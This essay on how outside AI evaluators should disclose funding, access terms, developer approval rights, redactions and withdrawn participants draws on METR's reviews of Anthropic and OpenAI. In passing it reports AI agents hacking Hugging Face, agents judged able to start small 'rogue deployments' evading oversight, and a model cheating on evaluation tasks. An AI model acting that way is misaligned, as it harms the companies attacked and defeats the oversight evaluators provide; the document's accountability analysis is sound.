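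The involvement of communications staff also raises a question, because they usually protect a company's reputation, which is not the purpose of a confidentiality check. They may only have been coordinating the report with OpenAI's own announcement. If so, an evaluator could briefly say that.

A more awkward case for OpenAI came that summer, when its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI agreed at the outset that they could describe the general scope and terms of their work, which avoided the problem of a confidential contract. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, but it let them report that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

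OpenAI's feedback also went beyond redactions, and Wijk and colleagues changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. METR had reported no changes of tone in its model evaluations. Such edits can correct unfair sentences or soften fair ones, so disclosing them is most useful with an example or two. For example, "We moved the section on monitoring to the end at the developer's suggestion" would let readers decide whether the change mattered.

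### Where the terms are harder to find

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership. That label does not show whether Anthropic could review or block the results. Anthropic announced its arrangement for the six METR employees, which included a promise of no veto, three weeks after the evaluation appeared, so that promise may not have applied to it.

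OpenAI's excerpts are likewise evidence only about OpenAI. Google, Meta or xAI may use stricter or looser terms, and a developer may offer different terms to paid contractors and nonprofits. Some terms are not public, including those of the commercial access programmes that Adan and colleagues studied.

An evaluator's own rules can make the terms harder to discover. METR's confidentiality policy also covers its relationships with developers. Under the policy, only the researchers directly involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to something, since a series of such answers would reveal what they do have. Staff may comment on developers using only public information.

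These rules help METR keep secrets that developers would not otherwise share. They also make outsiders unlikely to hear informally about an approval right that METR's reports do not mention, so written disclosure is the only dependable way for readers to learn of one.

### Five questions for a publication clause

A publication clause should specify who reviews the draft, on what grounds, and by what deadline. It should also specify what appeal is available and whether the evaluator may publish the clause itself. The table compares OpenAI's excerpts with invented wording that covers each of these points. The full contracts may cover points that the excerpts omit.

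| Question | OpenAI's excerpts | A clearer term |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | OpenAI, with no team specified | "The developer's security and legal staff will review the draft." |
| On what grounds? | No limit on the reasons for refusing approval | "The developer may remove only the kinds of information listed in Appendix A. It may comment on conclusions but not change them." |
| By what deadline? | None | "The developer will reply within ten working days. If it does not, the evaluator may publish." |
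| With what appeal? | None | "If the parties disagree about a passage, an independent lawyer will decide whether it fits Appendix A." |
| Can the evaluator publish the clause? | Only with permission, since the terms are confidential | "Either party may publish this clause." |

Review need not take long. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 14, 2025, and published the report five days later. Both organisations wanted it released. A deadline matters more when the developer would prefer that a report not be published, because without one the developer can delay it until after a launch without ever formally refusing it. The clause also needs to specify what happens if the deadline passes, because otherwise the deadline won't help the evaluator.

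Appeals are harder to arrange, because whoever hears one must see the withheld information. For example, a UK Parliament committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's November assessment of the company. In a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf because the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

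The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He argued that a good reason to keep information from the public was not a reason to keep it from a committee that would hold it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He answered the objection to publication, but sharing the report still carries the risk of a leak, which grows with each person who sees it.

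A contract could reduce that risk by naming one outside reader in advance. Evaluators already do similar work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its risk report, and METR's review covered the redactions for the public version. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality terms, could check a developer's redactions to METR's reports. This would require an evaluator that does not depend on the developer for its next project, and one may be hard to find in a small field.

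Permission to publish the clause should be the easiest term to obtain, since describing who reviews a report doesn't require revealing trade secrets. A developer that won't allow the full wording might still accept one sentence in the report, such as "The developer could have stopped us from publishing these conclusions."

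## Reporting redactions, withdrawals and findings left out

Readers need to know what a developer removed from a report, as well as what its contract allowed it to remove. A redaction is the removal of information from a published report, usually at the developer's request. A redaction statement is a sentence in the report telling readers whether anything removed mattered to its conclusions. Information can also be missing because a participant withdrew or the evaluator dropped a finding, and these omissions are not visible in the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, is a useful example because METR explained how its process allowed for redactions, withdrawals and dropped findings.

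### The terms of METR's pilot

METR ran a pilot to assess whether the AI agents that developers use internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, which covered February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

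The table gives the terms behind that conclusion.

| Term | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Named participants | The public report names all four companies |
| Private reports | METR first prepared a separate private report for each company |
| Control over non-public facts | Each company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself |
| No approval right | The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for approval |
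| Silent exit | A company could leave for any reason, without the public learning of it, until it approved the release of any non-public information |

Companies had previously required METR to submit some reports for approval, so METR considers the lack of an approval right a meaningful improvement. During the final week, METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments. But it warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

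### How a silent exit can hide a bad result

Suppose six companies join a study of how well they monitor their AI agents, and the evaluator finds serious problems at two of them. One of the two withdraws before publication, and the evaluator has promised not to mention it. Every sentence in the published report could be accurate, but the report would show serious problems at one company in five (20%) when the evaluator had found them at two in six (33%).

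The size and direction of the error depend on who leaves:

| Who leaves | What the report shows |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Two bad findings in six (33%) |
| One company with a bad finding | One in five (20%) |
| Both companies with bad findings | None in four (0%) |
| One company with a good finding | Two in five (40%) |

Withdrawals would cause no consistent bias if they were unrelated to the findings, as when a company is short of staff. But METR's terms made it more likely that withdrawals would depend on the findings. A company could withdraw until it approved the release of non-public information, which happened after METR had prepared the private reports. It could therefore learn what METR had found before deciding whether to stay.

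None of this shows that any company left METR's pilot. METR said participants were free to leave, but did not report that any had. Its home page lists Amazon and the four companies among those it has worked with "to pilot frontier risk assessments", but gives no dates. Amazon may have taken part in a separate pilot, so its listing there is not evidence that it left this one.

An evaluator that has promised to keep withdrawals secret will also find it hard to reassure readers that there were none. If METR announced that nobody had left this pilot, readers of its next report would look for the same announcement. If someone had left, omitting it would reveal the exit and break METR's promise.

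A finding by METR that agents at some companies could start a rogue deployment would still hold if another company withdrew. The more reassuring part of METR's conclusion, that agents could not make such a deployment highly robust, depends more on METR having seen the most capable agents, so it would be weaker if the company that had them withdrew.

Publishing the number of companies that joined would solve much of the problem. In the invented study, the evaluator could write, "Six companies joined and five completed the study." Readers would then know that one or two of the six companies had serious problems. The sentence does not name the company that left, but people might guess because the industry has so few leading developers. Participants would need to agree to this disclosure at the start, and some might decline to join. Whether the disclosure is worthwhile depends on how many would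 decline, since a pilot with four companies and an unreported withdrawal may teach the public more than a pilot with only one company and no withdrawals.

### Findings that METR chose to omit

METR explained that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. One result was the silent exit. Another was that METR set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions, so it let some pass that it might otherwise have challenged.

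In its report, METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgement. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report does not mark where. Losing them probably made the report less persuasive without changing its conclusions. But a reader who disagreed with METR about what was relevant could not find the missing details and challenge its judgement.

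In some cases METR also left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. Any careful author would drop such claims, but it is harder to know whether METR dropped weak, irrelevant praise as readily. METR lists these omissions among the effects of its relationships with companies, which suggests that it might have kept some of the claims if they had been about a company it did not depend on.

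METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. This is understandable, since a company that expects to come last has little reason to take part. But it makes the report much more useful to someone asking about the industry's risks than to a customer or regulator asking which company has the weakest safeguards. Anonymising facts has a similar drawback, because a problem attributed to "one company" casts some suspicion on all four.

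METR still stands by its claims and conclusions. It considers the pilot a good step towards an assessment that others can repeat, and thinks future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and the public. Its defence is plausible because it published admissions it could easily have withheld, and it says the omitted claims were minor, though nobody outside the process can confirm this.

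The redaction statement at the top of the report says that, except where noted, no redacted information from "any of the participating companies" was important to the conclusions. It does not cover claims that METR itself decided to omit. On a natural reading, it also would not cover evidence about a company that had withdrawn, since that company would no longer be a participant. An evaluator that lets companies withdraw silently could make this explicit by adding, "This statement does not cover any company that withdrew."

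### Redaction statements in METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models pose little risk of particular kinds of catastrophe. METR published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026, according to its list of updates. Both Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews can contain redactions. METR's statements about redactions sometimes cover the report and sometimes the review, so a reader comparing them needs to check which document each statement covers.

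| Review | What METR told readers about redactions | How much they mattered |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic made relatively small redactions to its own report and marked each one | Only details of how certain models differed were material |
| March 2026 | Anthropic made five labelled redactions to its own report | They had no large influence on METR's conclusions |
| May 2026 | Anthropic could veto METR's review but redacted nothing from it | Not applicable |
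| October 2026 | Anthropic could veto METR's review but redacted nothing from it | METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's review |
| November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's review | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions by four criteria, which other evaluators could reuse:

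- the general nature and extent of the redactions
- whether METR agreed with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of them were material to METR's disagreements with the report

The last criterion helped readers most. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by two models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, was low, but for Opus 4.1 its agreement relied on redacted information. It recommended that Anthropic summarise what was missing. The published report then disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute used to train Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. Readers still did not get the estimate, but they learned what kind of evidence supported the conclusion and that METR could not have reached it from the public text alone.

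In March 2026 METR also checked the reasons Anthropic gave for its redactions. Anthropic had marked four of the five as protecting intellectual property. METR thought that one of these contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added "operational security". METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. These criticisms are small, but publishing them gives readers more reason to believe METR when it accepts the rest of the redactions.

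METR dropped one of its objections after Anthropic privately explained why the model had become more willing to help with safety research. Anthropic's report does not include the explanation, so METR kept the objection in its March review and labelled it "resolved by private correspondence". The label is useful because readers can see that METR changed its mind based on evidence they don't have. METR also disclosed some less flattering facts from the same correspondence, including that an automated check for bad incentives had failed to run on 4% of the model's training environments.

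A report without redactions can still leave out something important. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not soon replace an entry-level researcher. It wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first suggested that it might, and Anthropic had followed up with each. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* disclosed that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which means Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

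METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate and relied on outside evidence instead. It also told readers that Anthropic's argument depended substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR had not reviewed whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A redaction statement would not have revealed the gap, because nothing in the report had been redacted.

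METR published two versions of this review and recommended the original, which lists the miscounted answer as a significant issue. The updated version leaves the issue out of its main assessment because METR expected Anthropic to correct the mistake. If METR had published only the updated version, readers might have concluded that Anthropic presented its evidence well from the start. The October 2025 review gives less detail about what changed. An earlier draft contained 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version contained nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. Readers know these totals but would need the draft to see which problems Anthropic fixed.

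*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that its feedback led to only minor changes. But the three METR researchers based the review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. An evaluator with limited access sees less confidential material that might need redacting. The absence of redactions is therefore much stronger evidence of openness when the evaluator had deep access than when it saw a single document, and readers should check the access terms before being reassured by it.

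This review appeared on October 20, 2026, five days after Anthropic announced closer access for METR staff. Anthropic could still veto it because the work had begun under older terms. In May, METR had said it wanted to limit companies to redactions and end general vetoes. By November, it had also secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing.

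### An assessment without most of its best evidence

Anthropic used the narrower power far more than it had used the veto. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research appeared on November 5, the same day as its last review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing, test scores and AI use. Anthropic paid METR nothing but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

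Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

Readers can still judge some of the conclusions for themselves:

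| Conclusion | What readers can see | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving faster than before | Scores on a combined benchmark index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | That the internal data are accurate |
| They are improving about twice as fast | METR's other methods of analysis give between 1.1 and 2.9 times | Why METR settled on two |
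| AI accounts for most of the speed-up | METR's guess of about 80%, which it calls substantially uncertain | Most of the reasoning behind the guess |
| METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | The conclusion only | The analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

The direction of the change is much more certain than its size, because even the lowest of these estimates is above one. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, and it got 1.4 when it included other developers' models. To explain the lower number, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

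Mowshowitz (2026) makes the point about bottlenecks in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment. (RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The conclusion about bottlenecks matters because a bottleneck could stop the speed-up from continuing, but it is also the conclusion readers are least able to check. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the public evidence.

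Redactions could make Anthropic's progress look slower than it is, because information that would help rivals probably concerns research methods that work. But METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. The missing evidence is therefore not necessarily more alarming or more reassuring than the rest.

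White, writing for Anthropic, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. This agreement gives the conclusions some support because Anthropic has seen all of the evidence, but it isn't independent confirmation, since a reputation for rapid progress can also help a company win customers.

Outsiders cannot easily assess Anthropic's reason for the redactions. If AI research is already accelerating dangerously, publishing methods that would speed up other companies could make the danger worse. Withholding them also protects Anthropic's lead. Both motives would lead it to remove the same passages, so readers cannot tell from the redactions which one mattered more. Byrne, whose parliamentary committee asked for the full version, wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

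There is also evidence that Anthropic did not use its power simply to avoid embarrassment. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

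Both descriptions of 1.97 are correct, but they give readers quite different impressions. Anthropic could have redacted the private figures but did not. Without an evaluator that had read both versions, the public could not have known that the company's wording concealed so much doubt.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that a trusted evaluator's verdict can make up for missing evidence. She works at METR but was giving her own views, about six weeks before the assessment appeared. She argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and because companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. If experts still disagree about how to interpret the evidence, a reader who sees only one group's verdict cannot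 tell how much it depends on that group's judgement. Her argument applies especially to METR's 80% estimate, which METR calls a guess.

### Subjects that developers leave out

Developers' reports can omit whole subjects. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) looked for seven subjects in 186 reports that developers published when they released their models, and in 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. The subjects were bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

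They scored each report from zero to three on each subject. A zero meant the report contained no evaluation, a one meant a vague mention, a two meant a concrete result with little explanation, and a three meant enough detail for a reader to understand the test. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Only 8% of the developers' release reports covered the working conditions of data workers and moderators.

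The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 partly reflects how the researchers found their sources. They searched for third-party work on these subjects and kept only peer-reviewed studies, apart from leaderboards and papers that team members suggested. A paper about bias will contain more detail on bias than a launch report that has to cover everything. The scores also measure how much an author reported, not how good the test was. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that developers report little on these subjects than that third parties test them well.

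The changes over time are harder to dismiss, because the researchers scored every developer's report on the same scale. The average score for reporting environmental impact fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Some of the fall is due to different companies releasing models in those two quarters, but the researchers also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for its early models but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Across all developers, the trend for bias is less steady, and the average score rose again in the last quarter studied.

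Ten interviews with staff at for-profit and nonprofit developers suggest why developers leave some topics out of their reports. One interviewee said of the environment that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said the company downplayed bias in the current political climate, and that evaluations often ran only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got more attention than the other subjects, which interviewees linked to companies' fear of reputational damage.

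These interviews are some of the most direct evidence that commercial pressure affects what developers publish, but ten people are too few to show how common this is. The interviewees also gave less troubling explanations, saying that several subjects lack good tests and that new ones take a long time to design. That may explain why developers report so little about privacy and data workers, but it cannot explain the fall in environmental reporting, because developers had already shown that they could do it. Meta averaged 2.75 out of three for environmental costs across the models studied, while Anthropic scored zero.

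Some of the researchers disclose that they had worked on models or evaluations in the study. Several of them work at Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which averaged only 0.43 and 0.61 across the seven subjects, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

When a launch report does not mention bias, readers cannot tell whether the developer never tested for it or tested and kept the results private. The interviews suggest that both happen. A developer could say which in one sentence, such as "We did not measure the energy used in training" or "We tested for bias but are not publishing the results." Neither sentence would reveal a trade secret. Outside evaluators can partly fill the gap on bias by running their own tests, but for energy use or the pay of data workers they need figures that only the developer has.

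### Secrecy about US government testing

Governments can leave the public with even less information. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

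A government, like any evaluator, has good reasons to keep some test details secret, but they do not apply to basic rules such as which models qualify for testing, who runs the tests and what happens if a model does badly. Unless those rules are public, a customer who hears that a model went through government testing cannot tell whether it passed anything. The government could also publish totals without naming companies, for example, "We tested nine models before release and raised serious concerns about two."

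A government could also create a selection effect by choosing which findings to publish. In 2025, the US Commerce Department published detailed results on the weaknesses of DeepSeek's models. If it publishes its findings about Chinese models but keeps most of its pre-release findings about American ones private, the difference between them will look larger in the public record than in the government's own evidence.

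## Writing the disclosure statement

By the time testing ends, an evaluator with good records knows who paid, which models it could not get, what access it had and what a developer removed from the report. It then must summarise those records in a few paragraphs that readers can understand. Several organisations have published advice on what an evaluation report should contain, but most of it covers test methods rather than developers' influence.

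### What six proposals ask evaluators to report

The proposals come from different kinds of organisation and have different purposes:

- *Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, explains how outside auditors could use confidential information to check AI companies' claims about safety and security.
- Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, propose a standard format for recording test results.
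- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from July 2026, is a best-practice guide from nine countries and the European Union. It covers tests that a computer scores.
- ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* is guidance from a Canadian government department.
- The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the Forum's member companies use outside assessors.
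- The playbook that OpenAI published in May 2026 gives the company's advice on testing advanced models and reporting the results.

The table compares their most relevant requests.

| Item | Most specific request | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | *Frontier AI Auditing*: any financial or advisory ties | ISED: the evaluator's relationship with the developer. Reuel and colleagues: whether the evaluator is the developer, an outsider or a collaborator |
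| Models considered | *Frontier AI Auditing*: the scope of the audit | ISED and OpenAI: the models tested, but not those left out |
| Access terms | OpenAI: the tools, safeguards, time and computing used in the test | The international network: the company that hosted the model, and whether safeguards were on. Frontier Model Forum: limitations in general |
| Versions tested | The international network: the version, and the settings that the evaluator tried and discarded | ISED and OpenAI: the version or system tested, and its settings |
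| Approval rights | *Frontier AI Auditing*: the terms of the audit and, where appropriate, the company's responses to it | None from ISED, OpenAI, the international network or the Frontier Model Forum |
| Redactions and withdrawals | ISED: how the evaluator created and checked any test data that it withholds | *Frontier AI Auditing*: a redacted public version, with the full report going to the company's board and sometimes to regulators |

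OpenAI's playbook ends by listing what a report should cover: the claim being tested, the tasks, the system, the budget, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, and the checks that the result is valid. These details help readers judge a score. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about six after METR discounted successes the model achieved by cheating.

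But the list names neither payment nor approval rights, and everything on it is subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns". OpenAI has published information about both elsewhere, including its contract excerpts, so the list probably omits them because the playbook focuses on methods. The omission could still have wider effects, because OpenAI hopes that the playbook will inform national and international standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives a similar list and explains that the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn standards into practical criteria for assessors. If those criteria cover only methods, an assessor could meet all of them without disclosing that its client had approval rights.

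ISED includes conflicts of interest in its minimum list and asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. The five "key takeaways" at the top of the guidance leave this out, so an evaluator who relied on them would miss it. ISED also does not mention a developer's right to block a report. That right is clearly part of the relationship, but an evaluator could read "relationship" as meaning only financial ties.

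The international network does not discuss interests, which is less surprising because its guide covers running automated tests and excludes the interpretation of results. Its request that evaluators disclose the settings they discarded is still valuable, because an evaluator that tries 20 ways of wording its questions and reports only the best score creates the same problem as a developer that tests 20 private variants. The network therefore recommends that evaluators adjust their method on one set of questions, typically 70% to 80% of the total, and calculate the published score on the rest.

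Reuel and colleagues based their format on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. They fill in the cards mostly by extracting information from existing sources, because evaluators have rarely kept filling in long forms. This makes the format easier to adopt, but automatic extraction cannot find an approval right that nobody has published. The label "collaborative" could also apply to both a university team that received free credits and a contractor whose client could veto the report.

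They applied the format to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and score. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had nothing to compare it with. Some of the missing settings may be public somewhere the underlying databases don't cover. Even so, evaluators often seem to leave out simple technical facts that nobody has much reason to hide. They are unlikely to be more open about facts that could embarrass a developer unless someone asks for them directly.

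*Frontier AI Auditing* goes furthest on contracts. It accepts that the exact scope of an audit may need to stay private, but argues that readers need to know who carried out the assessment, when, why and how. It also gives a useful yardstick for payments from other industries, where rules often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. The paper leaves open which threshold would suit AI, because an evaluator of advanced models has few possible clients and could easily exceed either.

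Narrower documents cover some of the gaps. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers report all financial and in-kind support, including free access to models, and explicitly mark any support from a company whose product they are testing. The VERSIO-AI checklist from Gringras and Salahshoor includes a question about why researchers tested a particular tier of a model family.

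SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biosecurity risks from AI models, has published one of the more complete disclosure policies. In it, SecureBio promises to state in every public report whether it received funding, which configurations of the model it had and for how long, and whether any redactions materially affected its conclusions. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information but have "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". SecureBio does not promise in the policy to list models it asked for and could not get, so an evaluator adopting the policy would need to add that commitment.

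### Legal duties and voluntary commitments

These proposals are recommendations that evaluators have no legal duty to follow. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report when they release a new one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million must disclose more, and can do so in the model card, the document that many developers already publish at launch.

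The extra disclosures include the results of catastrophic risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", according to a summary by another law firm, Mayer Brown (2025). ZwillGen paraphrases the second item as "whether" evaluators were involved. A developer could answer "whether" with a single word, while "extent" calls for some account of what the evaluators did. Even a fairly detailed account, such as "Two outside organisations tested the model for three weeks", could leave out who paid them and whether the developer could have blocked their findings.

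An earlier version of the bill contained a stronger measure. An analysis for the California Assembly describes amendments that would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with it, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that could affect society on a large scale.

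Developers that sign the chapter commit to having independent external evaluators test their models. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions: a developer can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. Readers therefore cannot assume that outsiders tested every model covered by the code. A developer that used an exemption could say which one in a single sentence.

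Signatories must also submit a report on each model, including details of external evaluations, before releasing it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Submitting a report does not make it public, so an evaluator that wants readers to know about its access and contract should publish those facts itself, even if the developer has already given them to a regulator.

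### A complete statement

The following statement is for an invented nonprofit that tested AI models for dangerous advice about medicines.

> On March 2, 2026, we listed nine models to test. We tested seven, and the developers of the other two refused us access. One had no staff to support us, and the other gave no reason. A charitable foundation funded this work. No developer paid us, but Developer A gave us free model use worth $40,000 at its launch price, about 4% of our income last year. We bought access to the other six models. One of our engineers owns shares in Developer A and took no part. Nobody who worked on the test had a financial interest, a job offer or a close relationship at any of the developers. Developer A gave us 12 working days with its model before release, both with and without safety filters. It has confirmed that it released the filtered version unchanged. We tested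 one version of each other model, as sold to the public. Developer A could remove confidential information from this report but could not block it or change our conclusions. No other developer saw a draft. Developer A removed three passages. Two described how its filters work and did not affect our conclusions. The third gave our results without the filters. Those results were our main evidence that the model is safe only while its filters work, so readers cannot check that conclusion. Apart from the three passages, we left out no findings. No developer withdrew after testing began. We recorded the access terms on April 3, before testing, and completed this statement on June 20.

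The numbers account for every model and every removed passage. The statement also gives negative answers, such as "No other developer saw a draft".

The most important fact in the disclosure statement is that readers cannot check the conclusion about the filters. Many people will read only the report's summary, so the nonprofit should repeat the warning there: "We base this conclusion on results that the developer asked us to remove." It should also include the warning in any press release that mentions the filters.

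Some evaluations need a longer account of access. The framework by Adan and colleagues suggests checking facts such as who was eligible for access, whether the evaluator could renew it, and what limits applied to use and publication. Another is whether the evaluator ran the model itself or worked on outputs someone else produced. In the example, the nonprofit ran every test. A team that instead received a file of answers from the developer should say so, because the developer could have chosen which answers to send.

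A developer sometimes also helps run the test. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared AI systems that answer doctors' questions, including one made by OpenEvidence. Its conflict of interest statement discloses that OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the people who answered the survey. The authors were not affiliated with the company. Three of them wrote the full statistical analysis plan in advance, and the one who ran the analysis did not know which system had produced which answers.

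The statement lets readers see where OpenEvidence could have influenced the result. The company had a role in collecting the data but none in the analysis. All the questions, answers and ratings are public, so anyone can repeat the calculations. But this would not reveal bias in how OpenEvidence collected the data, so its role there needed disclosing. The statement would be even better if it specified whether the company could have delayed or stopped publication.

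### The same facts in vague language

The nonprofit could have described the same evaluation like this:

> We tested seven leading AI models, using early access where possible. We thank the developers who supported this work. Our report was reviewed for accuracy and confidentiality, and we removed a small amount of sensitive information. We follow a strict policy on conflicts of interest.

The wording hides nearly everything a reader would need to judge the developers' influence, even though each sentence is defensible and the tone is more gracious than the full statement's.

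| Vague wording | What it conceals |
|---|---|
| "seven leading AI models" | The nonprofit wanted nine, and two developers refused |
| "early access where possible" | Only Developer A gave early access, and it lasted 12 working days |
| "the developers who supported this work" | Developer A gave free use worth $40,000, and the nonprofit paid for the other models |
| "went through a review" | Developer A carried out the review and had the power to remove passages |
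| "a small amount of sensitive information" | One of the three passages contained the main evidence for a conclusion |
| "a strict policy on conflicts of interest" | An engineer owned shares in Developer A and took no part |

The last row shows how vague language can also hurt the evaluator. The nonprofit handled the shareholding properly by keeping the engineer off the project, but readers of the short version cannot know that. If a journalist later found out about the shares, the nonprofit would look as if it had hidden them.

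"A small amount" is probably the most misleading phrase, because it describes the length of the removed text when readers need to know its importance. A single number can matter more than ten pages of technical detail, so an evaluator should avoid measuring redactions only by the number of words, pages or passages.

An editor can test a draft by asking whether each sentence would also be true of a very different arrangement. "We thank the developers who supported this work" would be true whether the developers had answered two emails or paid the evaluator's entire budget. The evaluator should replace such a sentence with an amount, a date, a name or a plain statement of who could do what.

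### When a fact is confidential

An evaluator often cannot publish everything that belongs in the statement, but it can usually tell readers that its disclosure is limited, what type of information is missing and how the gap affects the conclusions. METR does this in the redaction statements in some of its reports. The table gives invented examples.

| Confidential fact | What the evaluator can say about the limit | What it can say about the effect |
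|---|---|---|
| How the developer trained the model | "We relied partly on confidential information about the model's training." | "Without it, we would have rated the risk as moderate instead of low." |
| Questions about making poisons | "We are withholding all 60 questions because they could help someone cause harm. Two toxicologists wrote them, and a third checked the answers." | "Readers cannot check whether the questions were fair." |
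| A method of getting past the safeguards | "We found a method that works on this model. The developer and a government institute have the details." | "Our conclusion that the safeguards are weak depends on this method." |
| The size of a fee | "The developer paid us, but our contract does not let us publish the amount." | "The fee was less than 10% of our income and did not depend on the results." |

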